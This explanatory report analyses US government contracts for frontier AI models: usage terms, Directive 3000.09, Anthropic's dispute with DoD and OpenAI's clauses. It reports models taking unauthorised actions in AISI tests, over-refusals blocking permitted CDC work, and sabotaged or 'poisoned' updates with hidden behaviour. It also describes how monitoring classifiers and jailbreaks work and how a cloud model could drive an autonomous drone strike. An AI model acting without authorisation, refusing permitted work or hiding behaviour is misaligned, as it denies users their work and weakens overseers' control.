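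Moussouris and other experts raised practical doubts. Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre, which handles reports in VINCE, has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Most researchers will still report flaws directly to the software's maintainers. Industry groups have started similar projects, and Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. A central database of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for spies.

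Companies may hesitate to report a flaw before a repair exists because they worry about lawsuits or regulators. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, complained in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about what protection such companies would get. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised companies to consider liability and confidentiality before taking part. At Gold Eagle's launch, an official said that it relied on a 2015 information-sharing law due to expire that September, and would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

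The choice of the Treasury adds to the problem of trust. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but security researchers have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon centre for much longer. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from another new federal AI security project. Bracken (2026) then reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* on a congressional hearing that followed a breach of a Treasury system. The breach has no known link to Gold Eagle, but a company deciding whether to send the Treasury a list of unrepaired flaws will probably consider it.

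The government can contribute most by helping defenders decide which flaws to repair first. Private companies can already find and validate flaws well, but intelligence agencies may know which ones a foreign government is preparing to use. As with the nuclear indicators, officials could say which flaws are most urgent without revealing how they know.

### Whether close collaboration costs independence

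Almost all of this cooperation depends on the company's goodwill. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it needed in-depth access to do its work. A company that dislikes the findings could offer less access next time, and testers who know this might soften their criticism. Press reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from AISI suggest that the risk is real, although AISI later tested another Anthropic model before its release.

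Testers can also become less independent when they help build the safeguards they evaluate. The NNSA supplied the indicators for the nuclear classifier and then judged whether the classifier's scores were right, so it was partly checking its own work.

Supporters of close collaboration can reply that a more distant tester would find less. CAISI nearly dismissed the two faults in ChatGPT Agent as harmless, and a team with less time or knowledge of the system might have dismissed them. OpenAI says that AISI's special access exposed failures that real attackers would have struggled to find. That access also did not stop AISI from disclosing that the models took unauthorised actions during its July 2026 tests, which embarrassed both the companies and the institute.

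This reply works better for the institutes than for DoD. CAISI and AISI aren't buying a product and can compare several developers, while DoD takes advice on adopting AI from the companies that sell it. Khlaaf saw a conflict of interest in the companies' risk forecasts and added that the forecasts tend to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

The benchmark datasets are a less obvious source of dependence. If DoD gives a company its test questions, the company can improve its model on the tasks that matter to the military, but a high score on those questions is no longer strong evidence of the model's ability. DoD can keep a second set that no provider has seen, and have staff who did not work with the company decide whether the model passes. The institutes could similarly have one team help repair a safeguard and another test the finished version, under an agreement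 that lets them publish the result.

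## Writing permitted and forbidden uses into the contract

The contract has to settle what an agency may use a model for. At first, providers listed prohibited uses, which the agency agreed to avoid even where the law would allow them. DoD now wants contracts to permit "all lawful uses" instead, which makes the law the only limit. OpenAI's agreement with DoD combines the two approaches by allowing all lawful purposes and adding several named limits, most of which repeat existing rules.

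### From the January 2026 memorandum to the May agreements

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military before the dispute became public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 its policy for DoD work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. DoD had asked Anthropic the previous autumn to remove the remaining restrictions so that DoD staff, contractors and subcontractors could use Claude for any lawful purpose.

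Hegseth then turned this request into a rule for every supplier. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. He also wanted troops to have new models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to negotiate a list of forbidden uses with each company.

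Defense One (2026) explained that under the new standard, a use of AI has to meet only the legal test that DoD applies to force in general, not a stricter one for machines. In a January 12 speech quoted by LexBlog, Hegseth described responsible AI as truthful, secure and "within the laws governing the activities of the department". DoD had not yet released the standard contract wording.

xAI reached a deal for classified systems in late February, and OpenAI followed within days. Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. On March 25, six members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to OpenAI, Amazon, xAI and other companies that the standard created "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty" for American business. They asked whether the contracts required a human to supervise autonomous strikes, and whether any legally enforceable term prevented bulk surveillance of Americans.

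The eight agreements of May 1 allow "lawful operational use", and DoD disclosed almost nothing else about their terms. Warren cited a press report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. She also asked whether DoD had offered any of the eight companies narrower language that it had refused to give Anthropic.

In NSPM-11, issued on June 5, President Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

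The memorandum's wording is less clear than that. Its policies forbid a company from having the *capability* to block, degrade or secretly alter a system the military depends on, but do not mention usage policies. A written promise from the government gives the company no such capability, though threatening to withdraw the model if the promise is broken might come close. So a provider that insists on named prohibitions now risks its other government contracts too.

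### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar standard on March 6, 2026. Its clause, 552.239-7001, was meant for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. As Baker Botts describes the draft, the contractor would give the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also override any conflicting commercial terms, including a provider's usage policy.

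The law firm pointed out a problem for small suppliers. A company with 200 staff that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, even though its only agreement with that developer might be a standard online contract it cannot negotiate.

Industry asked for more time to comment, and GSA postponed the clause to a later update of the schedule, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA published a revision on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the broad licence and added protections for contractors, such as written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a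 Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) gives the draft's new title as "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which suggests a shift from controlling use to protecting data.

GSA's clause was still only a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, issued its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Civilian agencies therefore had no common "lawful purpose" rule at that point. GSA had to consult the whole industry in public, whereas DoD could negotiate with one company at a time and remind each that its competitors were willing to sign.

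### The arguments over Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic gave different reasons for each restriction. On lethal autonomous warfare, Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In a January 15 email to DoD, he wrote that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not questioning DoD's expertise in running operations.

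A developer is well placed to make this kind of judgement, much as an aircraft manufacturer sets the speeds and altitudes at which its aircraft can fly safely. If later models prove reliable enough in testing, the restriction will no longer be needed.

The objection to mass surveillance would still apply if models improved, and might get stronger. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency could already buy records of where millions of phones had been, but it lacked the staff to study most of them. That lack of staff protected people in a way that no statute did, and a model that can read all the records removes that protection. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

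NSPM-11 does not settle this concern because its general bar covers "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance but not lawful surveillance. EPIC, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

DoD's best argument is that it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Military leaders answer to an elected president, and Congress and the courts can restrain them, whereas a company's executives answer to its investors. Separate lists of forbidden uses for each provider would also be hard to follow, because staff would need to know which model was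 inside each tool before they could use it. A loose term such as "mass surveillance" could also cause a dispute about its meaning during an operation.

Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" suggests. The company could neither see nor block DoD's use of Claude, and Amodei offered several times to help DoD move to another supplier. But a company that can end a contract after a breach has some power over its customer, and DoD is entitled to refuse a product on those terms. The court ruled against the government's sanctions on Anthropic but agreed that DoD was free to choose its vendor.

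The appeal to democracy would be more convincing if Congress had legislated on these uses. The six senators accepted that binding rules are ultimately Congress's job, but thought it reasonable for providers to set limits on powerful products in the meantime. DoD must also agree to these restrictions, so the government can weigh them against the model's value each time it signs a contract.

DoD can answer concerns about reliability by saying that it tests weapons itself and doesn't need a supplier to forbid their use. How reassuring that is depends on how demanding the tests are. In his January strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. This gives a provider grounds to want its own limit in writing.

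According to OpenAI, DoD considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. If that is right, Anthropic's restriction would have blocked very little that DoD planned to do. But Anthropic and DoD may have defined mass surveillance differently. For example, Anthropic could count a search through lawfully purchased data as mass surveillance, while a DoD lawyer could consider it an ordinary intelligence task.

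### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's contract relies on *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), an internal Department of Defense policy that comes up repeatedly in arguments about autonomous weapons. The directive sets out how the department develops and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It replaced a 2012 version, and Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls it the first major update since then.

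The Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy classifies systems by what the operator does. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the directive's revision and the new working group that helps senior officials review proposed weapons.

- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it.
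- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but a person can watch and override it.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and prioritise possible targets.

Weapon designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Department of Defense's summary of the requirements. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and most that choose their own targets need senior approval before development and again before fielding.

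Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that passes the approval process can select targets by itself, and no human has to approve each attack. Warren adds that no law prohibits DoD from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive's central phrase because neither version explains what level of human judgement is "appropriate". Some flexibility is defensible, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to decide than a planner choosing a building to bomb, but a standard this loose is hard to breach.

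The directive also covers less than a contract might need to. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Officials can waive the directive, and the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* deals with when the defence secretary must give notice of a waiver.

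In NSPM-11, Trump ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. In a letter to DoD, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks to American troops. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Those rules would have to become law before they could replace the directive, which DoD can rewrite by itself.

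### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI published extracts from its agreement on February 28 and additional language on March 2. The company also announced three "red lines", which are simpler and stricter than the corresponding contract terms.

| Announced red line | Published contract term | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of these weapons where existing rules require human control | Any case in which no rule requires it |
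| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Important decisions that no rule reserves for a human |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with purchased personal data | Unintended collection, and surveillance of people who are not U.S. persons |

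The general permission lets DoD use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". Illegal use was already forbidden, but the reference to protocols might add a further limit. The published text does not name any protocols, so it would be hard to prove that DoD had broken one.

The ban on autonomous weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it covers only what another rule already forbids. Since no statute bans autonomous weapons and the directive calls for "appropriate" judgement, DoD could argue that an approved autonomous weapon falls outside the ban. The ban is also limited to models that direct weapons "independently", which excludes a model that recommends a target to an officer.

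The clause on other high-stakes decisions works the same way. It protects a decision only if some existing authority reserves it for a human.

AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems has to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment. The clause repeats this requirement from the 2023 directive, which it cites by date.

The intelligence clause requires DoD to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with surveillance statutes, an executive order and DoD's own directives, all of which already apply. The next sentence prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Almost any internal rule would make monitoring constrained, and DoD could say that openly sold data is not private. The limit on domestic law enforcement likewise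 exempts whatever the law permits.

A clause that repeats the law still has some value. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government broke its terms, so an illegal use would also give the company a contractual right to leave, though it could only exercise that right if it learned of the use.

The language added in March is better than what came before. It forbids DoD to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and DoD "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The words on purchased data add the most to existing law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company, but the ruling did not cover data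 that an agency buys. Warren writes that DoD regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information.

By accepting this sentence, DoD seems to have agreed to a named prohibition that is stricter than the law, only weeks after demanding that suppliers drop theirs. DoD might argue that the limit bans only surveillance that is already illegal, because the whole limit begins "Consistent with applicable laws". But that reading would make the words on purchased data nearly pointless, and a court would probably prefer one that gives them some effect.

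The word "intentionally" weakens the clause. If an analyst asks for everyone who met a foreign spy and the answer includes 40 Americans, the search may be allowed because nobody set out to monitor them. The clause also doesn't cover Anthropic's worry that a model could gather more than its user wanted. There is a good reason for the word, since without it one American's name in a foreign intelligence file could put DoD in breach. The parties could have kept it and added a duty to delete or seal what the system collects by accident, but the published text contains no such duty.

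OpenAI also reported that DoD had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. This exclusion could matter more than any of the contract's wording, because those agencies do much of the work that people worry about. However, the affirmation appears in OpenAI's commentary, not in the contract language it quoted.

*Later changes of law.* OpenAI says the agreement refers to today's laws and policies, so its models must keep to today's standards even if the government relaxes them. The published clauses only partly support this. They cite only one rule by version, the directive on autonomous weapons ("dtd 25 January 2023"), and that date appears in the sentence on testing. The ban on directing weapons depends on "Department policy" with no date, which most naturally means the policy in force when the models are used. The years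 in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978" are only part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times.

The difference began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. If a new version dropped a requirement for human control, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 testing standard but would have a weaker case on who directs the weapon. The unpublished part of the contract may fix all the rules as they stood on the signing date. A single sentence could do this by defining every law and policy named in the agreement as the version in force on February 27, 2026, unless a later version is stricter.

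### Google's and xAI's terms

No comparable text from Google or xAI is public. The Intercept obtained contracts for both companies, but these date from July 2025 and cover prototypes. Unlike OpenAI's amended contract, they have no section on "System Oversight".

Google and xAI may still have accepted limits. These would most likely appear in their equivalents of OpenAI's contract for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting to receive. OpenAI had also asked DoD to offer its terms to every AI company, but it is not known whether Google and xAI accepted them.

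The limited evidence available suggests looser terms for xAI and Google. The U.S. Senate letter to xAI in March stated that the company had reportedly agreed in principle to the "any lawful use" standard. Google dropped its ban on using AI for surveillance and weapons in 2025, so it had fewer restrictions to defend in negotiations. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions.

Even OpenAI's contract is only partly public, because the government redacted the whole oversight section. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the companies' close involvement in military development "casts some doubt" on the contractual limits they claim. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The extracts it published support that claim much better for purchased personal data than for autonomous weapons.

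### An analyst searches purchased location data

Suppose DoD buys a dataset showing where every phone in a US city has been for the past year, and an analyst wants to search it with a language model. The broker has replaced names with device numbers, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to link to a person. The analyst doesn't work for any of the intelligence agencies that OpenAI's agreement excludes. Whether the agreement permits the search depends heavily on the question the analyst asks.

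| Search | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | All lawful uses, with no other limit | OpenAI's March language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where has one known foreign agent's phone been? | Probably allowed, though the model searches everyone's data | Allowed if DoD may lawfully hold and search the data | Probably allowed |
| Whom did the agent meet? | Unclear: a narrow question that returns Americans | The same | Unclear: depends on whether the analyst meant to track Americans |
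| Which residents move in unusual ways? | Forbidden | The same | Forbidden |

To answer the question in the bottom row, the model has to build a profile of every resident and compare them all. Under "all lawful uses", DoD's lawyers would ask whether the department bought the data legally and whether the search had a proper purpose, such as finding foreign agents. The search could pass both tests and still cover every resident, because a purpose requirement limits why the analyst searches but not how many people the model examines.

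Named prohibitions stop this search but leave the middle row open to dispute, because a company and an agency could disagree in good faith about whether surveillance of 40 contacts of one spy counts as "mass" surveillance. They could avoid the dispute by replacing the word "mass" with a procedure: the analyst must start from a named foreign target, the system hides the identities of Americans in the results, and a lawyer must approve any request to reveal them. DoD could adopt the same procedure under an "all lawful uses" contract, but it could then drop it without asking the provider.

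### An officer approves machine-ranked targets within seconds

In the other case, a model ranks 60 possible targets and an officer has five minutes to approve or reject them, which is five seconds each. If the list is 95 percent accurate, three of the targets are wrong. An officer who sees only a name, a map and a score has little chance of finding them.

Using a model to identify targets is closer to current practice than having one run a weapon. The Congressional Research Service found that DoD was not publicly known to use any frontier model inside autonomous weapons, but The Intercept cites a press report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" while bombing Iran.

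Anthropic's restriction would probably not apply, because a human approves every strike. The company could argue that a five-second approval is meaningless, but unless the contract defined "lethal autonomous warfare", DoD could reply that the officer was in charge. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that people in the debate also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues that DoD should update its existing definitions.

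OpenAI's clause gives the same result, since a model that ranks targets for an officer does not direct weapons "independently". Under the directive, a weapon that fires at targets the officer chose is semi-autonomous, even if software ranked them. The directive might not cover the ranking software at all if DoD does not treat it as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should count as a weapon, because the software that selects targets now matters as much as the drone that hits them.

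A contract that permits "all lawful uses" leaves the law of war to determine how much review a target needs. That law requires commanders to take feasible precautions to check that a target is military. Five seconds of review might be enough when missiles are approaching a ship, but would be much harder to justify for a building that could be struck the next day. The law can forbid some rushed approvals that a ban on autonomous weapons would allow, but violations are usually established only by an investigation after the strike.

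Both approaches would work better with a term that sets standards for the quality of the approval. The contract or DoD's own policy could specify what evidence the officer must see and how long a review should take outside an emergency, and require a record of every rejection. DoD could also test the review by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If officers approve nearly all of the false targets, they are not exercising the judgement that the directive calls for.

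## Deciding which safeguards run in the deployed model and who controls them

A written ban on a use does not by itself prevent that use, so the provider and the agency also have to choose technical safeguards and agree on who runs them once the model is on a government network. Anthropic and OpenAI describe very different arrangements with DoD. Anthropic gave up nearly all technical control over Claude Gov when it delivered the model, while OpenAI says it still controls the safeguards around its models on classified networks.

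### The choices, from training to staff on site

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. The refusals are then part of the model's weights, so they work even on an isolated network. But the model has only the text it is given, so it can't check that someone asking about a dangerous virus works in a government laboratory. An agency that disagrees with a refusal may be able to change this behavior by adding standing instructions to every prompt, but often the developer has to retrain the model.

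*Letting classifiers block or only record.* The designers decide whether a classifier blocks the prompts and answers it flags or only records them. Blocking stops misuse immediately, but it also stops legitimate work whenever the classifier is wrong. If staff send 100,000 harmless prompts a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, blocking interrupts 100 tasks, some of which may be urgent, while recording gives someone 100 extra entries to check. A military customer therefore has a good reason to prefer recording, but recording doesn't stop misuse, and the records are useful only if someone reads them.

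The agency can keep classified logs to itself, let the provider's cleared staff read them, or send the provider only totals, such as the number of flagged prompts each month. Totals could alert the provider to a sudden change in use but would rarely show whether the agency had broken a term of the agreement.

*Choosing where the model runs.* In a data centre, every request can pass through the same filters before reaching the model. An "edge" device, such as a computer on a drone, has less room for extra software and may have no connection to anyone who could monitor it.

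*Installing updates.* Safeguards get weaker as people discover new jailbreaks. A provider that can install updates by itself can respond quickly, but the agency has to trust every change. An agency that tests and installs the updates keeps control of its system, but its safeguards will sometimes be out of date.

*Having provider staff on site.* The provider's cleared engineers can repair faults and may notice a use that looks wrong, but they can't simply describe a classified operation to executives without clearance. An engineer could see the customer break the contract while the people who could end it remained unaware.

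### Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified deployment

Claude Gov has a more limited version of the commercial Claude's monitoring software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court did not say whether anyone at DoD reads them.

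Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better, because commercial versions may refuse to work with it, according to the company's court filing, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The company said it can influence how the models behave for DoD only before they go into operational use. After that, Anthropic's bans on particular uses depend on DoD and its contractors keeping their word.

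In the post announcing its February 2026 agreement, OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the set of safeguards it runs with the model. It also says it will not give models without safety training to the DoD or put its models on edge devices.

| Choice | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Adapted so that the model refuses less classified work | Safety training stays in place |
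| Classifiers | Record risk scores but cannot block | OpenAI runs and updates them; it does not say whether they can block |
| Logs | Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the scores | Not disclosed |
| Location | Secure government systems, through partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| Updates | DoD tests and approves each new model | OpenAI updates the classifiers; the approval process is not disclosed |
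| Provider staff | Only with access that DoD grants and oversees | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |

OpenAI presents its approach as stricter than that of other AI companies, which it says have "reduced or removed" their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov's guardrails are reduced, but the court found that it still has some of the commercial protections. OpenAI's description is right that the usage policy is the main limit on what DoD does with Claude Gov.

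### A court record and a company's word

The facts about Claude Gov come largely from Anthropic. Its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the system in declarations for a lawsuit. The government had a strong motive to contradict them and, unlike Anthropic, had access to the deployed system, but it offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's account of how DoD tests new models. The declarations are therefore much stronger evidence than a company announcement, though weaker than an independent engineer's inspection would be.

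OpenAI's account is an announcement it published the day after reaching the deal, while explaining why it had signed when Anthropic had not. The "System Oversight" section of its contract might confirm the account, but it is redacted.

Some of the most important phrases are also vague. Researchers "in the loop" might approve sensitive uses, read the logs every week or just answer questions when DoD asks. "Full discretion" might let OpenAI block a request from a general, or it might only let the company choose which filters to offer DoD. Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the court quotes from a press report. He runs a competitor that DoD had cut off hours earlier, and the ruling contains no technical evidence for his remark. Neither he nor OpenAI has given outsiders enough information to tell whether he is right.

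OpenAI also says that its setup lets it "independently verify" that DoD stays within its red lines, partly by running classifiers. A classifier could probably recognise a request to build a profile of a named American. It would have much more trouble with a request to compare 60 vehicles with a description, which could be for a traffic study or a list of targets. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would need to know where the images came from and how the answer will be used. The cleared staff may be better able to find that out, if DoD lets them ask.

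### Testing the cloud-only claim with a drone

OpenAI says its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment", a claim anyone can check by reasoning about it.

A drone could circle above a road and send pictures over a data link to a classified data centre. Software there would prompt a language model to pick the vehicle in each picture that best matches a description of the enemy's trucks. Another program would turn the model's answer into a command, and the drone would fire without anyone having looked at the picture. The model would stay in the cloud throughout, and the drone would need only a camera, a radio and a weapon.

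This is an autonomous weapon under DoD's own directive, because no operator chose the target. The location of the computer makes no difference.

The data link adds delay and can be jammed. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second to reach the data centre and return, and the model might need several seconds to answer. That is far too slow to stop an incoming missile, but it hardly matters if the target is a parked truck. Jamming is a bigger problem, because a drone that depends on the cloud stops receiving instructions when it loses the link. This is partly why armed forces want autonomy on the weapon itself, so a cloud-only rule excludes an important group of weapons.

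Even jamming might not be enough if the designers split the work between the cloud model and simple software on the drone, made by a different company. The model could choose the target while the link was still working, and the software could steer the drone the rest of the way, without OpenAI breaking its promise not to put a model on an edge device.

Cloud-only deployment therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical but does not rule them out. OpenAI also relies on its contract, its safeguards and existing law, and those have to cover the drone in this example. The contract language OpenAI has published might not cover it if no law or policy required human control.

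Running the model in the cloud still helps OpenAI detect such a use. A classifier or an engineer might notice if a picture arrived every few seconds all night, always with the same question, because an analyst at a desk would not normally work that way. DoD could add a more direct barrier by connecting the model to any system that controls weapons only through a screen where a person has to approve each command. An inspector could check that barrier without reading any prompts.

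### Refusals at the CDC

DoD also worries that a safeguard will block work the government is entitled to do. Its main example is from 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In the California case, government lawyers repeatedly cited these refusals as one reason DoD had lost trust in Anthropic.

The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic acted in bad faith. The CDC was using a model built for the general public, not Claude Gov. The court saw nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or even careless, or that it disliked how the company fixed the problem.

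The CDC incident is better evidence of a practical problem. The ruling does not give the prompts, but a public health agency has obvious reasons to ask about germs that a developer would not want its model to discuss with a stranger. The model could not reliably tell the agency from a stranger, and the CDC needed the company's help to get its answers. Waiting for that help could be harmful during an outbreak or a battle. An agency can reduce the risk by testing its most sensitive tasks on the exact version it will use, and by agreeing in advance how quickly the provider must deal with a wrongful refusal.

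### The document on "minimal refusal rates"

DoD appears to have wanted a more general solution from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document lists work OpenAI would do for DoD, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

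OpenAI and DoD both deny that this became a contract term. OpenAI says the document was an early draft from DoD, that it rejected the wording, and that DoD agreed to remove it. DoD says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

Doubts about the document remain because of how the government handled it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The document was labelled version P00003, and a separate paper shows that both sides signed a version with that number on February 6, 2026. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow. The Intercept had not received it when the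 article came out.

DoD most likely asked for the wording and OpenAI turned it down. An agency can easily release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed contract could disprove it. DoD's denial is narrower because it covers only "active" contracts, and the parties signed a newer version on February 27. That version has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text below it. The final terms on refusals are therefore still secret, even if both denials are true.

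Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told the outlet that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean that the model should stop refusing legitimate military work. The public version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept set priorities for drone strikes, but a military planner might have a lawful reason to ask for that. A model for the armed forces would therefore have to refuse less often than one for the public.

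A single overall refusal rate can't separate good refusals from bad ones. Suppose DoD tests three models on 1,000 requests, of which the contract allows 980 and forbids 20.

| Model | Allowed requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| B | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Models A and B have the same refusal rate, although A makes no mistakes and B makes 40. A clause that required only the lowest refusal rate would favour model C, which helps with everything the contract forbids. A better clause would set separate limits on refusals of permitted work and answers to forbidden requests. DoD would then get a model that rarely refuses permitted work, and the provider could keep its safeguards.

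### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

DoD's case against Anthropic began with a fear of sabotage. In his memo of March 2, 2026, Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt DoD had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Government lawyers repeated the sabotage charge two weeks later, in a filing covered by the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a declaration the same day, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off DoD's use of Claude.

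Anthropic could not have done this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the company hands a finished model to DoD or one of its main contractors, it can no longer access the model, change it or shut it down. A deployed Claude is also static, so it does not change or degrade by itself. In its appeal brief, Anthropic said there was "no back door or remote kill switch".

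The finding covers only the model. A contractor that builds Claude into its software can change the standing instructions, the documents the model searches or the tools it can use. The same model might then give different answers in June than it gave in March, even though Anthropic changed nothing. An agency that wants a stable system has to control those changes as well.

The government soon changed its argument. In a new declaration on March 24, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later told the California court that real-time access was not DoD's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" replacement.

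In a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, DoD did not drop the point completely. According to Anthropic, Michael gave that court a list of ways the company could still affect its models after delivery. Part of the disagreement concerned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company replied that only DoD could give them access and that they would work under DoD's supervision. Anthropic was also careful to say only that it could not push "undisclosed or unsanctioned" changes. That leaves room for changes that DoD knows about and has approved, which any supplier can offer.

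The fear that a replacement model could be sabotaged is harder to dismiss than the fear of a kill switch, because DoD's tests could miss a rare hidden behaviour. But DoD decides whether and when to install the new model. The court also pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could try to hide something in an update. DoD had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim in court to have found any.

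Gregory Katsas, a judge in the appeal, raised a more convincing worry in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said AI changes so quickly that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one DoD would need three months later. DoD can reject a suspicious update and keep the old model, but then it falls behind. Every frontier model provider has this kind of power over its customers, and the best protection is to have a second provider ready.

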